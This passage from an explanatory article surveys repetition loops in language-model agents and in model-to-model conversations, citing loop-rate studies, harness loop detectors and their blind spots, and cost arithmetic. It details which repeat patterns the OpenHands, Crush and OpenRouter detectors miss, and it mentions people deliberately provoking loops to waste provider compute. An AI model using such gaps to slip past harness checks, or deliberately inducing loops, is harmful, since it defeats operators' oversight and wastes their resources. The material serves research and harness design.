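The two kinds of monitor also need different thresholds. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* points out that missing harmful content can be worse than raising a false alarm, so an operator may accept more false alarms to limit misses. With loops, it makes more sense to limit false alarms, because a miss wastes at most the output left under the limit, while a false alarm can ruin a sound answer. People can also provoke loops deliberately to waste a provider's computation, which is a good reason to keep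 a firm output limit in addition to any detector.

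## Repeated actions in agents

An agent can loop without writing a long answer. At each step, its harness sends the model a context (the text the model reads) containing the task and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with brief reasoning and a tool call, such as a command that runs a test. The harness runs the tool and adds the call and its result to the context for the next step. If every reply is a hundred tokens long, a limit on the length of a single reply never takes effect, however often the agent repeats itself.

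*DeLoop* defines an action loop as a step in which the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for a server it had not yet visited and got the position (3, 0). It did not mark that server as visited, so each repeated search returned (3, 0) again.

### How an action loop arises

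A failed step often changes nothing, so the model's next input is almost the same as its last. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes this in a model that had to open a lockbox by moving its joints. When a joint did not move, the model got no new information that might lead it to try another. Success rates were lower where more trials contained repeated sequences of moves (a correlation of −0.69), although a harder puzzle could cause both.

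In the most direct test of whether tool calls reinforce themselves, a record of a call in the context made an immediate repeat much less likely. Calls could reinforce themselves because every failed attempt stays in the context as an example of what to do next, and within one answer, each copy of a sentence makes the next more likely. *DeLoop* tested this at 300 points from Qwen3-8B's runs on CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks, by having the model choose its next step with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

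Even a low repeat rate per step adds up over a run. Qwen3-8B's runs with the full history averaged about 12 steps. If each step had a 3.3% chance of being a repeat, about a third of 12-step runs would contain at least one. The actual share was 29.0%. The comparison is rough because the 3.3% covers only repeats of the latest call.

Repeats also became more common later in a run. With the full history, they made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. This could mean that loops reinforce themselves, but hard tasks also last longer, and a later step has more earlier calls to repeat.

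When a run grows too long for the context, many harnesses replace the older steps with a summary. If the summary leaves out a failed attempt, the model may try it again. On CodeGym, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with at least one loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3% when the harness summarised the history at 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% at 2,048. With the 4,096-token limit, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context in 25.2% of runs. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Most of the increase therefore came from repeats of summarised calls.

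A model may fail to use a record of its past actions even when the record is in its context. In a test at points where the model had looped, it repeated the call in 43.3% of samples with no record of the call, 17.6% with a one-line note of the call and its result, and 15.3% with the full record. Over whole runs, however, loops still occurred in 52.0% to 62.7% of cases when summaries kept an explicit list or trace of past actions.

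The effect of summaries also varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44.0% of runs with the full history and 43.7% with summaries.

### How often leading agents repeat themselves

*DeLoop* also tested recent Gemini models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model of early 2026. The table gives the share of runs with at least one loop. The last two columns cover only tasks long enough to trigger a summary.

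| Model | Full history, all tasks | Summaries, all tasks | Full history, longer tasks | Summaries, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% | 61.9% |

According to the paper's main text, summaries made Gemini 3.1 Pro loop 2.9 times as often. That figure compares the longer tasks run with summaries to all tasks run without them. An appendix explains that, on the same tasks, the model looped 1.9 times as often with summaries. The harness also summarised the Gemini runs at only 1,400 tokens, or about a thousand English words, so the results with summaries come from a stress test.

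The rates without summaries are still much higher than those in *TIDE* (2026), which tested 17 models in five environments, from sudoku to online shopping. *TIDE* measures the share of an agent's actions that belong to a loop. That share was at most 0.2% in any environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, reached 63.3% in a game about crossing a frozen lake.

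*DeLoop* and *TIDE* count loops differently. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, and the fifteenth repeats the third and gets the same result. *DeLoop* counts the whole run as looping. *TIDE* counts a cycle only when the agent repeats it immediately, so it would not count this repeat. Together, the results suggest that leading agents fairly often redo a step but rarely get stuck. Neither *DeLoop* nor *TIDE* tested the current flagship models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

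*TIDE* also claims that larger models in a family consistently loop less, but its results contain exceptions. On the frozen lake, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct looped in 37.7% of its actions, compared with 32.0% for the 4B version.

Repetition is also common when several models work together on a task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such systems into 14 types. Step repetition was the most common type, at 15.7% of failures across about 1,600 recorded runs, according to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). In another 12.4% of failures, agents did not recognise when to stop, which can also lead to repeated steps. These shares may not hold for models newer than the 2025 study.

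Repetition often accompanies failure, but it is less clear how often repetition causes the failure. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs on CodeGym and 12% of the others. Task difficulty probably explains part of this gap, because agents are more likely both to repeat themselves and to fail on hard tasks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used the categories of Cemri and Pan to study agents that carry out investigations, found step repetition in more of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs (71%) than its failed ones (59%). Some of that repetition may have been useful checking.

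### A warning before the repetition

In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Keyu Duan, Shieh and colleagues looked for early signs of loops in agents that work through a command line. For each action, they measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its token probabilities. In runs that ended in a loop, this entropy drifted from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

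To turn this into a warning, they compare the entropies in a sliding window of recent actions with those from runs without loops. The Mann–Whitney U test checks whether the recent values tend to be lower by comparing each one with every value from the loop-free runs and counting how often the recent value is lower.

Suppose four recent actions have entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and five normal actions have entropies of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The first three recent values are each lower than all five normal ones, and 0.9 is lower than three of them, so the recent value is lower in 18 of the 20 comparisons. If both groups came from the same distribution and the values were independent, a count of 18 or more would occur about 3% of the time.

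If the software runs the test at every turn, a 3% error rate would produce an average of six false warnings over 200 turns of normal work. Neighbouring actions also tend to resemble each other, which violates the assumption that they are independent. An agent can be very certain for a good reason, for example while applying the same small correction to 40 files.

In response to the warning, the researchers tried either raising the temperature or replacing the agent's history with a summary. Klear-8B-SFT, a small open model, looped in 26.7% of runs with neither change, 22.9% with a higher temperature and 24.5% with summaries. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the rates were 13.7%, 8.2% and 9.6%. Raising the temperature reduced loops more, but the researchers prefer summaries because summaries better preserved the accuracy of strong models.

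Summaries reduced loops here but increased them in *DeLoop*. A summary can remove repeated steps that encourage further repetition, but it can also remove the record of what the agent has tried. The first effect may matter more when an agent is already heading into a loop, and the second when the harness summarises routinely at a low limit. Nobody has compared the two cases with the same model and tasks.

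### What loop detectors compare

Most harness detectors wait until the agent has repeated itself. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a detector that is on by default and examines everything since the user's last message. It looks for five patterns:

- the same action with the same result, at least four times
- the same action ending in an error, at least three times
- at least three messages in a row from the agent without user input or progress
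- two pairs of actions and results that alternate for at least six cycles
- repeated errors caused by a full context

When it finds one, it marks the conversation as stuck and can stop the run.

OpenHands detects repeated actions by comparing the tool, the content of the action and the agent's stated thought, so if the agent runs the same failing command ten times but explains it differently each time, the actions do not match. A varying result can also hide a loop. Test programs often print how long they took, so "3 failed in 2.31 s" and "3 failed in 2.28 s" count as different results if the tool reports them as ordinary output.

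Crush, another open-source coding agent, uses a simpler rule. According to its source file *loop_detection.go*, it computes a signature for each tool call and reports a loop if one signature appears more than five times in the last ten steps. If an agent alternates between two calls, each appears exactly five times in ten steps, so the detector never reports a loop. A test in *fix: detect and stop tool call infinite loops*, a change to Crush's code, confirms that five appearances do not trigger a report.

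OpenRouter also offers developers a detector. It counts a repeat only if the model has received the first result, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. Calls to other tools do not reset the count, but changing the arguments does. The developer sets the threshold for each response.

The table shows how these rules apply to some typical sequences.

| Sequence | OpenHands | Crush | OpenRouter |
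|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, result and stated thought | Detects it at the fourth copy | Detects it at the sixth copy, but never before step 10 | Counts each repeat |
| Same call and result, new wording of the thought | Misses it | Detects it | Counts each repeat |
| Two calls that alternate | Detects it after six cycles | Misses it | Counts repeats if the calls use different tools |
| Three calls in rotation | Misses it | Misses it | Counts repeats if the calls use different tools |
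| Same tool, slightly different arguments each time | Misses it | Misses it | Resets the count |
| Regular checks on a job that is still running | False alarm if the thought stays the same | False alarm after enough checks | Counts each check as a repeat |

Loops in which the agent changes its arguments are the hardest for all three to catch. An agent looking for a missing file might search for "config", then "config file", then "configuration", and find nothing each time. No two calls match, but the agent may be making no progress. A rule loose enough to catch this would also catch an agent that is properly narrowing down a search.

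Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, has a loop detector that stores the latest tool call and a count of its repeats, tracks repeated sentences, and periodically has a language model check the conversation, according to its type definitions (Google, 2025). The model check could catch alternating calls or changed arguments that matching repeated calls and sentences would miss. *Module loop_guard* documents a detector modelled on Gemini CLI's. On the first match, the harness tells the agent to take a step back, and on the second it stops the run. The same page states that two other coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have no loop detection, but this is an outside developer's claim and may no longer be true.

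### Repetition that an agent needs

OpenHands' own demonstration shows how a detector can stop legitimate work. The user tells the agent to list the files in a folder five times in a row. After the fourth time, the detector marks the agent as stuck, even though the agent is doing what the user asked.

A loop detector that compares results as well as calls avoids many false alarms. In Qwen3-8B's CodeGym runs with the full history, 8.9% of actions repeated an earlier call and got a new result, while 6.6% repeated one and got the same result. A detector that compared only calls would have flagged more useful repeats than useless ones.

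Comparing results does not help with a job that takes an hour, because every check returns "still running" until the last one. OpenClaw has a separate detector for this kind of polling, which users must turn on. Its code change *feat: add configurable tool loop detection* sets default thresholds of 10 repeats for a warning, 20 for a critical alert and 30 for a general cut-off. An agent that checks once a minute could still reach the warning threshold in about ten minutes. A tool that waits for the job to finish and reports once would avoid the repeated calls.

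### Why blocking a repeat does not restore progress

When a harness detects a repeated call, it can refuse to run it, but the model still has to find something better to do. *DeLoop* tested a blocker that refused exact repeats and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs that executed a repeated call fell from 57.3% to 5.7%. But the model still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It took almost as many steps as before, and its success rate hardly changed (25.3% compared with 25.1%).

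A reminder can work better when the agent has already finished its task. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses open models to analyse genetic sequencing data. The models sometimes repeated a tool call instead of stopping. The harness then prompted the model to write a summary, which ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In the other two, the agent ran until it reached its limit on calls. The 14 cases came from only six sessions, so the success rate is uncertain.

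Training can make a model less likely to propose repeated actions. *DeLoop* pairs each looping call with the first different, non-looping action that the agent took later in the same run, and trains the model to prefer the later action. This lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 6.1% and shortened its average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Success rose more for larger models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B.

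Part of training's effect on Qwen3-8B came from the model answering sooner. At points where the untrained model had looped, training raised the share of next actions that ended the task from 3.6% to 24.0%. On 164 tasks that the trained model answered within four steps on average, both versions succeeded in 30.1% of runs, but the untrained one took 13.0 steps and the trained one took 2.7.

### What a long loop costs

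The cost of an agent grows faster than its number of steps, because the model reads the whole context again each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the first step reads 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and so on. The total after n steps is

1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

An agent therefore reads 325,000 tokens in a run of 25 steps and 20.1 million in a run of 200, about 62 times as many for eight times the steps. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the shorter run costs $0.65 and the longer one $40.20. If the agent made no progress after step 25, more than 98% of the tokens it read in the longer run were wasted.

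Many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed. If that text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, the 200-step run costs the same as 2.19 million full-price tokens and the 25-step run the same as 55,000, so the longer run is still about 40 times as expensive. Limiting the context to 50,000 tokens would reduce the number of tokens read in the 200-step run to at most 8.8 million, but the summaries needed to stay within that limit can also cause loops.

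A cap on steps limits how long a loop can run, even if nothing detects it. Calute, a small open-source harness, allows 25 tool calls per turn by default. A wrapper for OpenHands from Stanford's Hazy Research group allows 20 steps per run. These caps would stop all the loops in the table above, including those the detectors miss, but they would also stop a sound repair that needs 40 steps.

The number of steps an agent takes can be a poor measure of spending. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro - Tool Call Looping Bug - Reason for v high bills?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported a bill of more than £400 for 83 calls in one day, or nearly £5 per call. The user blamed a tool-call loop that sometimes lasted 37 hours. The report is unverified, but a daily limit of 100 calls would not have prevented such a bill, while a spending limit could have.

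In the example with 1,000 new tokens per step, a budget of one million tokens stops the agent after 44 steps. If the agent began looping at step 10, the budget prevents the remaining 156 steps of a 200-step run, but the task is no nearer completion than at step 10. A larger budget would usually just let the loop run longer. A budget also can't undo the agent's earlier actions, so if each step in the loop sent the same email to a customer, the customer has received it dozens of times.

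## Loops between models in conversation

Agents usually loop when their task stalls, but two models that are only talking to each other often end up repeating themselves too, even without a task.

In the usual experiment, researchers connect two copies of one model so that each receives the other's messages as if a user had written them. They start the conversation with an open instruction such as "You have complete freedom", and the copies alternate up to a limit, often 30 turns. A copy can end its message with an end token, but the software then requests a reply from the other copy, so neither can end the conversation.

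### Claude's "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes the best-known result, from conversations between two copies of the model. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages of empty space. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training.

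The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations, 96 times on average. The spiral emoji's average of 15 uses per conversation can mislead, because a single conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses and about five in six conversations contained none.

Some later accounts overstate how common the ending was. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole progression, and the forum comment *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the figure at about 100%. Anthropic's figure of 90% to 100% refers only to the early talk about consciousness. The card says that "most" conversations reached the ending, and even the most common emoji appeared in only 65.5% of transcripts.

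Giving Claude a specific task or role made the spiritual bliss state rarer but did not prevent it. In automated safety tests where it had one, Claude reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one interaction, Claude started by planning a hidden criminal network for an auditor trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and ended with short Buddhist phrases.

### Later Claude models

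Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations with itself. Each conversation began with a variant of "You may act freely in this open-ended context" and lasted 30 turns. The table shows one common ending for each of four models.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
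| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

Spiritual bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, but other kinds of repetition took its place. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, typically about its own experience.

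Two copies of Mythos Preview fell into a semantic loop while trying to end a conversation. After they wrote a sonnet together and began saying goodbye, one promised not to answer if another symbol came. The other thanked it and declared this the last word. The next message was a turtle emoji, and the goodbyes continued.

The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no section on conversations between copies, so it is unclear whether the pattern continued in those models.

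### Different models, different endings

In an informal experiment in early 2026, models from several developers each talked to a copy of themselves for 30 turns. Each model received the system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five open-ended opening lines. The endings differed between models but were roughly consistent across the five openings.

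OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design systems. One pair drafted successive versions of a "Growth Contract" for someone's career, and each copy asked the other for details of a job that neither had. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into strings of invented words in capitals. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. Its copies discussed self-awareness, said goodbye, exchanged empty messages, and remarked that the silence had become a loop too.

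Two copies of GPT-5.2 also fell into a verbatim loop in a conversation that opened with a request to talk about climbing. They discussed how to answer someone who argues that one gym's difficulty grades are harder than another's. One copy polished a one-line reply, and the other sent it back unchanged. They then shortened it to "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale", and exchanged those two lines repeatedly.

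The experimenter next tried forbidding GPT-5.2's usual pattern. A new system prompt called for a natural conversation and had nine rules banning frameworks, numbered versions, code and decision trees, among other things. The copies began by discussing why busy days can feel unsatisfying, but by turn 22 one was offering a branching system in which a person picks two words and receives a matching ten-minute task. The final message was a short set of rules for writing a rough paragraph.

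The rules explicitly banned decision trees, so a gap in the rules doesn't explain why the pattern came back. In three further runs with the same rules and climbing as the topic, the copies stayed on climbing but ended up analysing a climber's fall as a chain of causes, much as GPT-5.2 normally analyses a procedure.

Pairing different models did not reliably prevent loops either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant to honour it. Sonnet then pointed out that they were building on their own output and proposed stopping. Grok agreed, but the two still ended up exchanging the same row of symbols, much as Claude's answer thrashing continued after it recognised the problem.

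These results are suggestive at best, because five conversations per model are too few to estimate a rate and the experimenter identified the endings by reading transcripts. The Claude Opus 4.5 runs may also have used a different system prompt from the one reported, since the copies recognised at once that they were two AIs, which they would not have learned from the reported prompt.

### How the endings change during training

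The same experimenter tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's open models, to see when these endings appear. The table combines results from two versions, one trained to answer directly and one trained to reason first.

| Training stage | What the conversations became |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Repeated bullet points about safety policy, followed by growing chains of postscripts |
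| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | Verbatim loops in every conversation, with whole paragraphs going back and forth |
| Preference training (DPO) | Varied material, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story that kept advancing |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | The richest conversations, on subjects such as physics, gene editing and the vampire squid |
| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Short, meditative messages in four of five conversations |

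Conversations between copies of the released models covered a range of topics and had no one typical ending. They sometimes fell into farewell loops, in which each copy wished the other well in slightly different words.

Compression gives a rough measure of verbatim repetition, because repeated lines shrink much more than new text. Four sets of transcripts from the reasoning version at step 1,000 of fine-tuning shrank by factors of 17 to 54, while the set from after DPO shrank by a factor of 16. This agrees with the table, but the wide range at step 1,000 shows how much results vary between runs.

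The results for the early stages of training resemble those for single answers, where preference training removed most of the loops that fine-tuning had left. Reinforcement learning, the late stage, lowered loop rates further in the Jais 3 models and Liquid AI's small model, but in OLMo it seems to have replaced varied conversation with a new kind of repetition. Training a model to finish mathematics problems may do little to prevent loops in conversations that have no answer to reach.

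### Debates between pairs of models

Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 topics, including school uniforms and the death penalty. In each 20-turn debate, they instructed one side to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. Some debates paired a model with itself and others paired different models. An eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for 10 turns. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

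The researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. They then asked whether a model's final messages, or endpoints, form a region of their own. For model A, they computed

S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of B, the model that gives the lowest value. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and the researchers take this as evidence of separate regions.

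But the score cannot fall below 1. If d is the distance between the centres of the two groups, then

D(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + d², and so S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + d²) / W(A)

Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, because d would be zero and W(B) would equal W(A). A score above 1 therefore doesn't show whether the regions are separate. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

The paper's other tests are more convincing. The researchers shuffled the model labels 1,000 times and found that the real labels grouped the endpoints better than chance, though the grouping was weak (0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1). Repeated runs ended in similar regions, and different models still drifted apart when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing ones. Each model evidently has a characteristic way of ending a debate, but the endings overlap between models.

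An attractor in the strict sense should also draw debates on different topics closer together. This happened in three of the eight models. In the other five, including both Claude models, debates on different topics were further apart at the end than at the start.

### How paired models affect each other

To measure whether two different models become more alike, Ko and Geiping compared two distances:

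C = 1 − (distance between their endpoints when they debate each other) / (distance between their endpoints when each debates itself)

If two models' endpoints are 10 units apart when each model debates itself and 8 apart when they debate each other, C is 20%. C averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings. The endpoints of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano came 68.0% closer, while those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash did not come closer at all.

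The researchers also measured how far each model moved towards its partner, on a scale where 0 is the model's own usual endpoint and 1 is the partner's. Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.67. The paper describes GPT-4.1 nano as especially malleable, but that model was paired only with GPT-4o mini, so the figure may reflect the pairing. The paper also describes Claude Haiku as dominating all its partners, but its advantage over Qwen 3.5 was close to zero and well within the margin of error.

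Models also picked up specific habits from each other. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku repeatedly asked whether the two sides had tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash-Lite began to comment on the conversation in the same way. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini praised each other until their messages contained little else. Both models had instructions to argue a position, so a clear role did not prevent the loop.

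### When a recurring theme becomes a loop

A conversation becomes a loop when new messages stop adding anything. Returning often to one subject is not enough, because two people who always talk about football can still say something new each time. Claude's conversations about consciousness, GPT-5.2's procedures and OLMo's fantasy story all had a recurring theme while they were still developing, before they became loops.

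Models can also reach such a theme without a partner. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted single GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep attending to their own processing. The models reliably described some form of experience, and their descriptions were more alike across the three families than those from the control prompts. The paper calls this an attractor state and compares it with Claude's spiritual bliss. The results are evidence for a shared theme, but the models produced structured reports about experience, not repetitive output.

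Word overlap helps tell the two apart. Ko and Geiping scored it based on the longest series of words that two consecutive messages share in the same order, where 1 means identical messages. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, this score rose over the debate and settled at about 0.67 to 0.85. For Grok and Claude, it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2.

Vocabulary also shrank in all the models, but the measured similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell. The researchers conclude that the content of the debates remained distinct, which is plausible for Claude and Grok. But when two messages share most of their words in the same order, repetition seems the simpler explanation, and the paper's examples from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano support it.

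A detector that compares whole messages could catch GPT-5.2's two lines about climbing grades but would miss most of Mythos Preview's goodbyes. A detector that examines one output at a time, as vLLM's does, would miss both, because each message is a separate output and a line that appears once per message never repeats within an output.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that conversation amplifies a small bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (June 2025) compares Claude's conversations to a game in which an image generator repeatedly copies its own pictures and ends with a caricature. In a conversation, each instance of Claude would reply with slightly more warmth or wonder than it had just read. Suppose a theme fills 2% of the opening message and its share grows by a tenth with every message. Thirty messages later, it would fill about 35%. If its share shrank by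 a tenth with every message instead, the theme would nearly disappear.

This accounts for the gradual build-up in Claude Opus 4, and it is a larger version of the way repetition reinforces itself within a single text. It does not explain why one model drifts towards bliss and another towards procedures. Feedback also seems to amplify models' style more than their opinions. In Ko and Geiping's neutral conversations, models settled at a steady level of support for a proposal instead of becoming increasingly extreme.

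The experimenter who compared the frontier models suspects that a long conversation between copies is so unlike assistant training that the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training. Models that simply continue text are prone to repetition, and OLMo's earliest fine-tuning checkpoint repeated itself the most crudely. But the later results fit this explanation poorly. OLMo's verbatim loops consisted largely of polite offers of help, which it would have learned from assistant training. Its meditative messages became common late in reinforcement learning, when the model was furthest from its pre-trained state.

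The evidence best supports the idea that habits from assistant training contribute to these loops. All OLMo checkpoints of a given version share their pre-training, so the differences between them must come from later stages or from chance. The way Claude's conversations end also changed between generations, but Anthropic may have changed the pre-training data too.

The set-up makes such habits easy to trigger because both copies act as the assistant. An assistant thanks the user, offers a refinement and asks what the user needs. When the user is another assistant, it does the same in return, and neither makes a new request. GPT-5.2's climbing conversation followed this pattern almost exactly.

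Having one copy play a human user only partly prevented the loops. With Grok, the conversation moved from spreadsheets to video games and fantasy football, and the messages became more and more frantic. With Claude, the simulated user said goodbye, but the two copies kept exchanging hearts before the simulated user described the laptop closing.

Amplification and assistant habits are compatible explanations, because training could give each model a bias that feedback between the models then amplifies until it dominates the conversation. No experiment has yet separated the two, for example by training a model to change one habit and measuring where its conversations end up.

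### When neither side can leave

One possible objection is that the experiment itself causes the loop, because the software still requires a message from each copy after both have said goodbye. The closest a copy can come to stopping is to send a single emoji or an empty message. On this view, the emoji exchanges of Claude Opus 4.6 and the circular farewells of Mythos Preview show what a model does when it has to continue a conversation it has finished.

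When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversations with each other at any time, the copies did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, emoji and silence. The degenerate ending therefore depended mostly on the copies being unable to leave.

Anthropic does not report how many conversations had the option to exit or how the copies used it. An exit might suit Mythos Preview even better, since more than half of its conversations ended in talk about being unable to finish, but Anthropic reports no results for Mythos Preview with that option.

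Loops can also develop without a second model. In another Anthropic test, a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi". The model was confused for about seven turns, then invented serial stories or newsletters that grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". Having to keep answering messages without content was enough to produce an ending much like those of conversations between copies of the model.

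The objection does not cover every case. OLMo's fine-tuned checkpoints could start repeating identical exchanges within the first few turns, well before a conversation would normally end. GPT-5.2's copies were still polishing their line about climbing when they began to repeat it. In a debate about violent video games, Nemotron repeated slogans word for word from one turn to the next without any goodbye. An exit option might have cut these loops short, but only if the model had used it.

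Developers who connect models to each other can therefore address farewell loops by giving each model a way to end the conversation, and they can limit the number of turns in case no model uses it. Neither measure helps when two models still have work to do but have started agreeing with each other instead of doing it.
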